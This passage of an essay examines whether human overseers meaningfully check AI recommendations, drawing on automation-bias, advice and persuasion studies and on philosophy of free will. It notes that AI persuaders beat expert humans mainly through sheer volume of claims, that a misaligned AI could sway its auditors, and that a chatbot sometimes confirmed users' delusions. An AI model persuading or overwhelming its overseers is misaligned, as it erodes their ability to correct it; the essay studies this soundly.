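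Which kind occurs may depend on how much work the checking takes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe early experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which all the relevant information was easy to reach. People who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted this information. Skitka and colleagues think that vigilance and effort matter far more than beliefs about computers when information is harder to obtain. In the benefits office, the caseworker's response to a contradictory document on the first page of the file would depend on her trust in the system. If she had to make a phone call to get the document, the outcome would depend mainly on whether she made the call.

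People can also miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Mosier and colleagues described these *omission errors* in 1998 and found that experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones. The caseworker would make such an error by passing over an obviously suspicious claim because it has no banner. An office that studies only its flagged claims will never find these errors.

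Jovchevski and colleagues also report a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the wrong recommendations. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in medical tasks that people performed with nothing else competing for their attention.

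*Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, summarises their autumn 2021 experiment at ETH Zurich on what happens when people are allowed to correct the system. They had 292 students predict other people's maths test scores from short personal profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other humans. The researchers matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and truthfully told the students that both were equally good on average.

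When students could not adjust the model's estimates, they chose to use it 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimates raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments lowered accuracy. They were less likely to adjust an estimate from the model than an almost identical one from humans, which looks like automation bias. A human safeguard would need to correct large errors more often than small ones, and by more. But whatever the source of the estimate, the students were less likely to correct large errors, and when they did, they tended to change the estimate by less.

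The students may have left large errors uncorrected because they lacked the information to spot them. They saw only a short profile, and the model probably erred most on people whose profiles were misleading. If someone with an unpromising profile is brilliant at maths, nothing in the profile will alert the student either. The result would then apply fairly well to caseworkers who have only the system's data and no time to look further, but poorly to those who can find new evidence.

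### When people turn down good advice

Many people also rely too little on good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with advice from a language model. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less and less of the advice as the session went on, even though it was always appropriate and participants never learned whether they or the model had been right.

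The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own opinion. To test this, they withheld the model's advice on a random subset of decisions for some participants, and told these participants that it advised selectively. The self-perceived experts then accepted more of the advice they got, and their acceptance declined less over time. Participants with little confidence in their own expertise tended to accept less. The influence of equally good advice therefore depended on how often it came and how much expertise people thought they had. Wolczynski and colleagues measured perceived expertise, not skill in finance, but they point to a similar pattern among professionals. In a 2022 field study of diagnostic radiologists, staff in two of three departments found the AI tools so taxing to engage with that they stopped using the output in their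 judgements.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, the abstract of a talk, makes a more worrying claim. He argues that people misperceive difficult cases as easy, and therefore follow a decision-support system least where its advice would help them most. (He concludes that, in some situations, people should commit themselves in advance to deferring to the AI.)

Himmelreich's argument is compatible with the film trivia experiments, in which people with access to the model consulted it on nearly every hard question. Those questions were obviously hard, whereas Himmelreich is concerned with cases that look easy and aren't, such as a claim with neat but forged payslips. A caseworker could follow the flag whenever a file looks unclear and overrule it whenever a file looks clear, but be wrong about which files are clear. The abstract contains no experiment or figures to support the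 argument, so for now it is best treated as a plausible hypothesis. A good test would compare how often people follow advice on cases that look equally easy to them but that unaided people get wrong at different rates.

If Himmelreich is right, sceptics are wrong to think that the system sways the overseer in the cases that matter most. But that doesn't make oversight effective. An overseer who rejects advice because she can't tell that she needs it is acting for her own reasons, which have little to do with whether the advice is wrong.

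Giving overseers more help doesn't always improve their decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported two studies of *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one study, some of the people answering questions saw opposing arguments, and in the other, some received guidance from the model on what to research. Neither group did better overall than people who only consulted the model. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, and the questions were in fields where participants were unlikely to know anything it didn't.

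People don't always prefer an AI adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the values of 121 participants from the US and the UK, then showed them three AI advisers discussing eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The first adviser recommended what the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second made the same recommendation for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's values but reached the opposite conclusion. Participants most often wanted to ask the third adviser, which received 40% of the choices. That preference weakened when they chose an adviser for new tasks. The more freedom a task gave the AI, the more often they chose none, from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting it act on their behalf.

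Park and colleagues measured whom people would ask for advice, but not whether the advice changed anybody's mind, so their results can't show how large the influence is. They also inferred which option each participant favoured from the questionnaire, and may have got some of these wrong. But the results suggest that people pay attention to a recommendation's reasons separately from its conclusion. A caseworker might stop a payment she would otherwise have continued because she finds the system's reason appealing, but if the system gives its reasons, she can at least notice a bad one.

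### Systems that hold a conversation

The software in the benefits office shows a banner and one line of text. A chatbot can also answer the caseworker's objections, and there is now good evidence of how persuasive that can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI.

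The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers. They beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and done paid research on them. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

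Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of what it writes. When the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at telling when the AI or human was making things up. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05). The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a caseworker who decides the same morning would do so before it faded.

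Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. Unlike auditors, their participants were online survey takers with no case file, no duty to get anything right and no penalty for being wrong. The AI also had instructions to persuade them. Policy opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so the experiments measure how far people moved but not whether they moved into error. A caseworker, by contrast, can look up whether an employer's record is out of date. Still, if volume is what persuades, a chatbot that produces 300 words in under a second could overwhelm an overseer who has ten minutes per claim, which a red banner couldn't do.

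Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use rather than running an experiment. They had language models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions are out of line with her values. On this definition, deferring to an AI is disempowering only to the extent that it has one of these results.

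Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, for instance where Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 0.01% of conversations. With moderate cases included, the overall rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted out of line with their values appeared in 0.018%. The researchers think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not go back and tell the chatbot.

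Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, and users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The rise may partly reflect a change in who was leaving ratings, and they don't attribute it to any single cause. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% fell within one step of a human's rating, but the scale has only four steps, and a conversation that a human would rate "moderate" could still be classified as "severe".

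None of these conversations was known to involve an overseer reviewing a system's recommendation, and the researchers had no comparison group who faced the same decisions without Claude. The low rates are therefore no reassurance about the benefits office. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment on a chatbot's advice may never mention it to the chatbot, so the transcript may look normal. To measure the influence on professionals, researchers would need an experiment in which caseworkers handle similar claims with and without the chatbot, and they would need to know which of its recommendations are wrong.

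## When the overseer's decision is fixed

Experiments that compare decisions made with and without a recommendation can measure how much it influences people, but not when their decisions become fixed. Suppose the caseworker sees the red banner at 9:10, reads the file for nine minutes and clicks "stop" at 9:20. If nothing in the file could have changed her mind after 9:10, reading it and clicking were both formalities. But if a payslip on the last page would have led her to continue the payment, she was still a check on the system at 9:19, even if the banner had strongly influenced her.

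A sceptic could try to strengthen the case against oversight here by arguing that a person's will is always settled before she signs anything. But "settled" can mean at least three things:

- *Physically determined*: the earlier state of the world, including her brain, together with the laws of physics, allows only one decision.
- *Decided before awareness*: processes in her brain have made the choice before she is conscious of choosing.
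- *Fixed*: no further reason would change the decision.

Premise 1 of the sceptic's argument is about whether evidence can still lead the overseer to depart from the AI system's output, and so whether her decision is fixed. The other two premises matter only if they imply that her decision is fixed.

### Fixed relative to what?

A decision is fixed by time t, relative to a set of interventions S, if no intervention in S made after t would change it. In symbols, let D be the decision the caseworker actually reaches, and D(s, u) the decision she would reach if intervention s happened at time u. Her decision is fixed by t relative to S if D(s, u) = D for every s in S and every u later than t.

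It follows that a decision fixed by 9:10 is also fixed by 9:15, since anything that happens after 9:15 also happens after 9:10. Adding interventions to S can make the decision fixed later, but never earlier. For example, a reminder that employers' records go out of date might not change the caseworker's mind, while a call from the employer would. Her decision is then fixed relative to reminders but not to phone calls, so asking whether her mind is made up only makes sense if we specify which interventions we mean.

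For oversight, S should contain the kind of evidence that *ought* to change the decision. If the claimant has admitted the fraud and the bank statements confirm it, it is fine for an old gas bill to have no effect on the caseworker's decision.

A decision can be physically determined without being fixed. A spreadsheet's total is determined by its entries, but on Monday it isn't fixed relative to entries that someone makes on Tuesday. Conversely, if a caseworker has resolved to decide by tossing a coin, and coin tosses are random enough, there may be no earlier physical state that determines the decision, but it is still fixed relative to every document in the file.

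### What the volition experiments timed

The idea that people decide before they are aware of it owes most to an experiment published in 1983 by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues. They asked participants to make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes how participants watched a dot circle a clock face about once every 2.5 seconds, noted its position when they first felt the urge to move, and reported that position a few seconds after moving. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

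*Volition and the Brain* reports that the build-up of brain activity began 635 milliseconds before the movement on average, with a range from 1,200 to 225 milliseconds. The urge to move came only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Some neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers concluded that the conscious self merely confirms what the brain has already determined. *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges “on the way to integrative human neuroscience”* describes this radical position and its critics. If the position were right, everyone would be like a caseworker who signs off on a system's flags.

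Soon and colleagues adapted the method to a brain scanner in 2008. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) review this line of work and describe neural correlates of a decision that appeared hundreds of milliseconds, and in some studies seconds, before people reported having decided. Even a signal that comes seconds early can predict a choice without the choice being fixed. If a scan correctly predicted, six times out of ten, which of two buttons someone would press, it might have detected a leaning that the person could still abandon, or a firm choice that the scanner measures poorly. To find out which, an experimenter would have to intervene after the signal and see whether the choice changes.

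The times people report from the clock are also unreliable. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* concludes that they are imprecise at best, and at worst made up afterwards from what people saw and felt. Many of these concerns apply to the scanner version too. *The performance of mind* raises a conceptual objection, that Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move before any readiness potential began.

 

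Only awareness of exactly when the movement would start came late, whereas a caseworker has to decide whether to stop a payment, not in which half-second to press the key.

### Noise that looks like a decision

Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, questioned whether the readiness potential is a decision at all. In their model, activity x in the motor system drifts up and down, and a movement begins when x crosses a threshold. In simplified form, over each short step of time Δt,

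x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, steady push (the participant knows she should move at some point), and k is a leak that pulls x back down. The push brings x close to the threshold, and random fluctuations mostly determine when x crosses it.

In that case, the smooth build-up comes from how researchers average their recordings. If someone averages a river's level over the hours before every flood, the average climbs steadily towards the top of the bank, because the sample contains only hours that ended in a flood. On other days the river may have risen just as far and fallen again. Libet's method likewise averages only stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement.

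Schurger and colleagues tested this on 16 people. They fitted the model's parameters to how long participants waited before moving, and the same parameters closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96). They also interrupted participants with clicks at unpredictable times and told them to move as fast as they could when they heard one. The fastest third of responses followed a raised build-up that had begun before the click. Participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't know was coming, so the build-up looks more like a fluctuation that happened to be near the threshold.

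On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, which is when participants reported the urge to move (152 milliseconds on average). Schurger and colleagues say they have shown that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity, but haven't proved that it does. The possibility is still enough to undercut the inference from an early build-up to an early decision.

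### The point of no return

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, came closer to testing whether a movement is fixed, because they intervened. They had participants play a "duel" against a computer that read their brain activity. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the game, a green light came on, and after about two seconds participants could press a foot button whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed before a red stop light appeared. At first the stop lights came at random. The researchers used the brain activity recorded in this stage to train a classifier, which then detected readiness potentials as they arose and switched on the red light.

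Participants could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, provided that the red stop light came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement. In the terms defined above, the movement was fixed by about 200 milliseconds before it started, relative to a set containing only the red light. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, using another method, had put the limit at about 130 milliseconds. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, by the group that ran the duel, says that the limit probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether it has passed.

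In Schurger's model, people commit to a movement 150 milliseconds before it begins, yet they could no longer cancel it once the 200-millisecond point had passed. The tasks differed, but the gap may also be partly due to the time people need to see a red light and act on it. A light that comes on 180 milliseconds before the movement might be too late even if the brain is still undecided.

### Choices with something at stake

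Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary with deliberate choices by showing 18 people pairs of non-profit organisations. In the deliberate trials, the participant chose which of the two would get $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, each organisation got $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The screens and key presses were the same in both kinds of trial.

| | Arbitrary | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
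| Average time to respond | 0.99 s | 2.33 s |
| Choices that matched the person's earlier ratings | 52% | 91% |
| Participants with a significant build-up in the last second | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Averaged over participants, the readiness potential was clear before arbitrary choices and didn't differ significantly from zero before deliberate ones. Deliberate choices took longer, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only the faster deliberate choices with the slower arbitrary ones. It is less certain that the signal was absent before deliberate choices. The first analysis was inconclusive, and a second, which used a different baseline, gave moderate evidence of absence. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a small readiness potential.

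High stakes alone don't seem to abolish the readiness potential. *To jump or not to jump* recorded similar readiness potentials before 192-metre bungee jumps and 1-metre jumps. This is compatible with Maoz's result if the jumpers had already decided to jump and were only choosing when, as Libet's participants did. The signal may depend on whether the person is weighing reasons for one option over another just before she moves, though neither experiment tested this.

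The experiments are therefore weak evidence about case decisions. *Action fluency and conscious intention* defines volition as a cluster of features: the person is conscious of the action, it is spontaneous, it has no immediate external trigger, and it is goal-directed or responsive to reasons. Actions in Libet's task are spontaneous but involve hardly any reasons, whereas a flag triggers the caseworker's decision, and she has a file full of reasons and minutes to consider them. Her finger may well pass a point of no return 200 milliseconds before the click, but that rules out a change of mind only after that point.

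Even if her brain did settle the matter before she was aware of it, the decision could still be a good check. If she reads the clearing payslip, her brain settles on "continue", and she notices a second later, the payslip has still changed the decision, which is what premise 1 requires.

### Whether a veto has causes too

Libet himself didn't think his results ruled out free will. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, he held that the conscious mind can veto an impulse that began unconsciously, as when someone feels the urge to hit another person and refrains. This looks like a model for human oversight, in which a person can block what the system proposes.

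The obvious objection is that a veto must have causes too. The blog post *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), about the Schultze-Kraft experiment, points out that cancelling a decision is itself a decision, which can have the same kinds of physical and neural antecedents and might be just as predictable from a brain scan. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the veto to escape causation.

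An overseer's veto doesn't need to be uncaused, though. If the caseworker blocks a stop *because* the employer has told her that the record belongs to someone else, then the employer's message caused the veto, as the office would want. A veto with no cause would be about as useful as the random rejections of a colleague who approves one claim in ten.

A better complaint about the veto as a model is that it can only suppress actions. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* notes that ethically correct behaviour may require a positive action. In the benefits office, phoning the employer is one such action. A caseworker who waits for an impulse to veto may never make the call that would give her a reason to veto.

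### If physics settles everything

A sceptic who gives up the argument from neuroscience can still argue from physics that earlier physical states determine every decision. Some scientists disagree, including Mitchell (2025), whose *Undetermined* replies to the biologist Robert Sapolsky's argument that people have no free will because their biology and history make a single outcome inevitable. Mitchell holds that prior causes can contribute to a decision without making it inevitable. Neural processes are noisy, and no brain could settle in advance how much each consideration should count in every situation, so people have to work out what matters as they go, much as judges do when the statutes don't dictate a sentence.

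The second part of this reply proves less than Mitchell wants. A person also has to work through a long division, even though its answer is fixed from the start. His observation that people can reason about their reasons and change their minds while deliberating is more useful here. It implies that decisions often stay open for a while, which could be true whether or not physics is deterministic.

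There is a more radical argument, on which the caseworker's intention does nothing at all. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* runs roughly as follows:

1. Mental states *supervene* on physical states, which means that nothing can change in the mind without some change in the brain or body.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (*physical causal closure*).
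3. So the click has a sufficient cause in the caseworker's brain, and her intention, as something mental, has no causal work left to do.

If this argument is sound, it applies to every decision anyone makes, so it can't be a special objection to overseeing AI systems. It would, however, cast doubt on the ordinary idea that the overseer's act carries out her plan to accept or reject a recommendation.

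Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, reply that Kim treats two different claims as one. Physical determinism is the claim that the laws of physics and the physical state at one time fix the physical state at another. Causal closure is a claim about causes, and the equations of physics don't distinguish causes from effects. For example, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without specifying which produces which. To express that pushing a cart harder makes it speed up, but that nobody can control the push through the cart's acceleration, we need something like a := f/m, where := means that the right side sets the left. Similarly, heating a room changes a thermometer's reading, but tampering with the reading doesn't heat the room. They argue that because causal closure can't be stated without this extra vocabulary, physics can be deterministic without closure being true.

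The difference between the claims doesn't yet show that closure is false. The argument that it is false relies on the *dual-laws model*, one possible example of a deterministic system with higher-level causes.

The difficulty for any such model is finding something at the higher level that can be changed separately from the lower level. The average temperature of a house supervenes on the temperatures of its rooms, so nobody can raise the average without warming a room. It therefore makes little sense to call the average a cause of the warm room. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, accept that a single quantity of this kind can't be a cause, and look for a quantity that can be.

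The house could also have a controller that follows a rule, such as keeping the bedroom as warm as the hallway. It measures the difference between the two temperatures and adjusts the valves until they match. If someone changes the rule to keep the bedroom as warm as the kitchen, no room changes temperature at that instant, but the controller now measures a different error and the valves begin to move. The choice of rule is the variable one can intervene on.

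In the dual-laws model, the rules are equations built from functions, which in a brain would be neural networks. A sequence of labels c determines which functions to use and in what order, and so sets an error function, e := s(c). Lower-level states x, such as the activity of neurons, change under their own law to bring the error e(x) to zero. The sequence c changes under a separate law. Ohmura and colleagues call a change in c a *supervenient cause*, and feedback control carries its effect down to the neurons.

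*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) links this to the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking adjusts neural activity to satisfy the current equations, and slow thinking changes the equations. The caseworker might be using fast thinking when she looks for further mismatches between the claim and the employer's record, and slow thinking when she asks whether the record is the right thing to compare the claim with. This example is an extrapolation, since these papers concern mental causation, consciousness and agency, with free will mainly as background, and don't apply the model to the supervision of AI.

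Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that the model falls outside Kim's argument, because he didn't consider higher levels made of many elements. But the controller's rule has to be stored somewhere, for instance in a chip on the wall, and *Causal Stance* accepts that the higher level includes additional physical entities that select and order the functions. Kim could answer that these physical entities are the cause, so closure survives. The model is deterministic only if the full physical state includes them. Closure then fails only because, in the model, part of the physical world is labelled "mental".

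Ohmura and Kuniyoshi describe their two levels as ways of speaking, not two kinds of thing, and they grant that Kim's conception of causation is coherent. They have shown that a psychologist can talk of mental causes without contradicting physics. That is a useful result, but it doesn't refute the view that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for anything else.

A simpler reply to Kim is to count an intention as a cause if the action varies with it while other things stay fixed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses such a definition, which also matters to whether the system or the overseer is the source of a decision.

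An overseer's decision can be determined without being fixed. In a deterministic world, earlier states determine both whether a late payslip arrives and what the caseworker decides, but it can still be true that *if* the payslip had arrived, the caseworker would have continued the payment.

### The caseworker at three moments

Some overseers' decisions are fixed in some respects before they see the AI's recommendation. If a claims reviewer follows every flag, then once the overnight run has flagged a claim, no document added to the file will change his decision. His decision is therefore fixed relative to documents before he arrives at work. It is still open relative to the flag itself, because he would continue the payment if the IT department deleted the flag before he saw it.

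When the caseworker sees the flag at 9:10, the effect of contrary evidence may depend on how it reaches her. A document on page 14 that clears the flagged person helps only if she reads that far, but the same document might change her mind at once if it appeared in a window on her screen. Her decision could therefore be fixed relative to documents in the file but open relative to documents put in front of her. The weak automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, would look like this. In the strong form, people see the evidence and follow the machine anyway, so the decision is fixed in both cases.

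Suppose that at 9:18 the overseer has chosen "stop" and is about to confirm it at sign-off. At 9:19, the employer emails to say that the income belongs to another person of the same name. If she would read the email and switch to "continue", her decision wasn't fixed at 9:18, even though she intended to stop and was about to confirm. It was fixed if she would confirm before reading the email. The table gives the latest moment at which each kind of change would still alter the decision for three invented overseers, in a case where it should.

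| | Reads the file | Reads only the screen | Follows every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a clearing document to the file | Until she finishes reading | Until the overnight run | Until the overnight run |
| The document appears on the screen | Until the click | Until the click | Never, once the flag is there |
| Someone deletes a mistaken flag | Until the click | Until the click | Until the click |

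All three overseers click at the same time, and their clicks look identical in the office's log. The first is a check on the system because she keeps her decision open while she examines evidence the system may have missed. There is no harm in her making up her mind after that, and she has to at some point, because claimants are waiting for their money. The problem is an overseer who makes up their mind before considering the evidence.

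After the caseworker clicks to stop a payment, the office may still be able to reverse the stop until that evening's payment run, but someone has to make a new decision to do so. A supervisor who signs off on the stop before then adds a check only if evidence could change her decision, and she may be looking only at the caseworker's signature and the flag.

Contrary documents that arrive late are probably rare, which makes them harder to handle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, which are among the cases where oversight matters most. An office can't learn much about its caseworkers' openness to contrary evidence by waiting for such documents.

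### How an experiment could date the decision

An office could instead adapt the method of the duel with the red light. It would prepare test claims with wrong flags and deliver a document showing that the flag is wrong at a random moment: with the file, just after the flag, or after the caseworker has picked an option but before she confirms it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caseworkers decided correctly in 80 of 100 claims when the document came with the file, in 75 when it came just after the flag, and in 30 when it came after they had picked. Then the flag alone would have fixed few decisions, and most of those fixed early would have been fixed around the time of picking. If accuracy instead dropped right after the flag, the sceptic's worry would be much better founded. The test would date decisions only on average, for the same reason that nobody can tell in a single trial of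 the duel whether the point of no return has passed.

Another approach is to vary whether people record a judgement before they see the system's flag. One group reads the file, writes down "stop" or "continue", then sees the flag and makes a final decision. The other group sees the flag from the start. The written judgement shows what people in the first group had decided before the flag could influence them. If many of them switch after seeing it, their decisions were still open to influence from the recommendation.

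A difference between the groups' final decisions would be harder to interpret. People may stick to a judgment simply because they have written it down. If the judge-first group follows fewer flags, this could be because the flag didn't steer their reading or because they had already committed to a judgment. A third group that forms a view without recording it would help separate these explanations. The researchers would also need to know which flags are wrong.

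In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved people away from ratings they had already given, which is some evidence that people can still change a judgement after recording it. But everyone in the opinion experiments gave a first rating, so the results can't show whether giving it made people harder to persuade. Survey takers also have less reason than a caseworker to defend what they wrote.

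An overseer who records a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation could also commit to it too early and reject a correct recommendation. A caseworker might write "continue" because a claimant's payslips look in order, then refuse to change her decision when the system correctly flags them as forged. Her judgement would be independent of the system but wrong, and the office would keep paying a fraudulent claim.

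## Which kinds of freedom an influenced decision keeps

Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is that a decision shaped by the thing overseen is not the overseer's own. Whether that is true depends on what makes a decision someone's own, and philosophers have given several rival answers. They mostly had criminals, addicts and victims of manipulation in mind, but each answer also implies whether a caseworker who stops a payment after seeing a red banner has made their own decision.

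### Being able to do otherwise

On the most familiar account, a person decides freely only if she could have decided otherwise. Some philosophers take this to mean that she could have made a different decision even if the whole past, including the state of her brain, had been exactly the same. Whether anyone has that ability depends on physics, not on whether an AI system made a recommendation. Others take it to mean only that she would have decided otherwise if she had wanted to. A caseworker reviewing an AI system's recommendation has this weaker ability as long as the reject button works.

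The weaker ability is cheap, though. Take the colleague who stops every flagged payment. If he had wanted to continue one, he would have clicked "continue" and nothing would have prevented him. He just never wants to once he has seen a flag, whatever is in the file. (Someone with a phobia of dogs would likewise stroke the dog if he wanted to, but the phobia keeps him from wanting to.)

The philosopher Christian List makes the ability to do otherwise part of a longer test. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he proposes three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for free will:

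- *Intentional agency*: she acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: she has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: her beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what she does.

The caseworker meets List's conditions for free will. She wants to protect both public money and honest claimants, she can stop the payment or continue it, and it stops because she intends it to. List doesn't require her to have controlled where that intention came from. He points out that if free will required control over everything that had shaped a person's preferences and beliefs, nobody would have it. This directly answers premise 3, because the flag is just one more thing that shaped her intention.

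But the colleague who rubber-stamps recommendations passes too. He has a goal (an empty queue by lunch), he can press either button, and his click carries out his intention. His rubber-stamping seems free, since nobody is making him do it, but it gives the claimant no check on the system.

List defends the claim that a free choice requires alternatives against the case of Martin Luther. Told to renounce his criticism of the Church, Luther allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this to be a free choice without an alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. A caseworker who would never cut off a claimant she knows to be honest is in Luther's position, and nobody should want her to be more flexible. Asking whether she and the colleague each had an alternative doesn't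 reveal that her firmness depends on what she knows about the claimant, while the colleague is equally firm on every file.

### Frankfurt's hidden intervener

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done anything else. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in and make him decide in favour. But Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but this hardly seems to excuse him, since Black played no part in what he did.

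Suppose a manager in the benefits office has a device of this kind and wants a particular payment stopped. The caseworker reads the file, finds that the claimant has admitted the fraud, and clicks "stop", so the device does nothing. If Frankfurt is right, the decision is as much hers as it would have been without the device.

Robert Kane, David Widerker and others have objected that it is unclear how Black can tell what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign in Jones guarantees his decision, the example assumes determinism, and the two sides disagree partly about whether determinism leaves room for freedom. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones can still decide the other way before Black reacts, so he has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have responded with more elaborate cases, and the debate is still open.

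Oversight can take place before the outcome is known. Even if the caseworker deserves full credit for her decision to stop the payment, it would also have stopped if she had been reviewing an honest claimant's file. She may be responsible for the decision without having had an alternative, but the claimant needs her to be able to decide differently.

### Wanting to be moved by what moves you

Frankfurt's own 1971 account of free will concerns how a person's desires fit together. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as to click "stop" and move on. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move her to act. She acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict fails this test because he takes the drug while wishing that the craving did not move him.

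A caseworker who goes along with the system's flags because it is quicker, and dislikes herself for it, resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Another caseworker might have compared a year of flags with how the cases turned out, and decided to trust the system about mismatched addresses but not about income. The system strongly influences this second caseworker, and she is entirely content with that. On Frankfurt's account her decisions are her own, so premise 3 is false in her case.

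The account has a gap because it concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. A caseworker can wholeheartedly endorse her trust in a system that performs poorly, and years of working with the system might even have produced that endorsement.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think moral responsibility requires *guidance control*, which depends on how a decision comes about. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out their two conditions for it. First, the process that leads to the act must be moderately *reasons-responsive*, meaning that it lets the agent recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Second, the process must be the agent's own, which requires her to believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may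 praise or blame her for them.

To apply the theory, we keep the process that actually produced the decision and ask what it would have done with different reasons. The manager's idle device isn't part of that process, so Fischer and Ravizza can agree with Frankfurt that it doesn't matter. The caseworker passes the test because a document that clears the claimant would change her decision. Her colleague looks only at the banner, so he fails, even though he is freer than she is in the sense that nobody has a device trained on him.

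That doesn't excuse him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows what kind of procedure she has chosen, so she is responsible for the result and can't blame the coin. The colleague likewise knows that he has stopped reading files.

Fischer and Ravizza's standard for acting on reasons is also lower than an office's should be. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the process behind a decision must recognise reasons in a regular pattern, but it need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. That may be enough to justify blame, but an overseer who noticed every bad flag and overruled one only when the claimant was crying in front of her would meet the standard and still let most of the errors through.

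### Freedom from someone else's arbitrary power

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices without having to take her interests into account. On his view, she is unfree even if the other person never uses that power. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree even if he does as he likes all day, because he can do so only if the master lets him.

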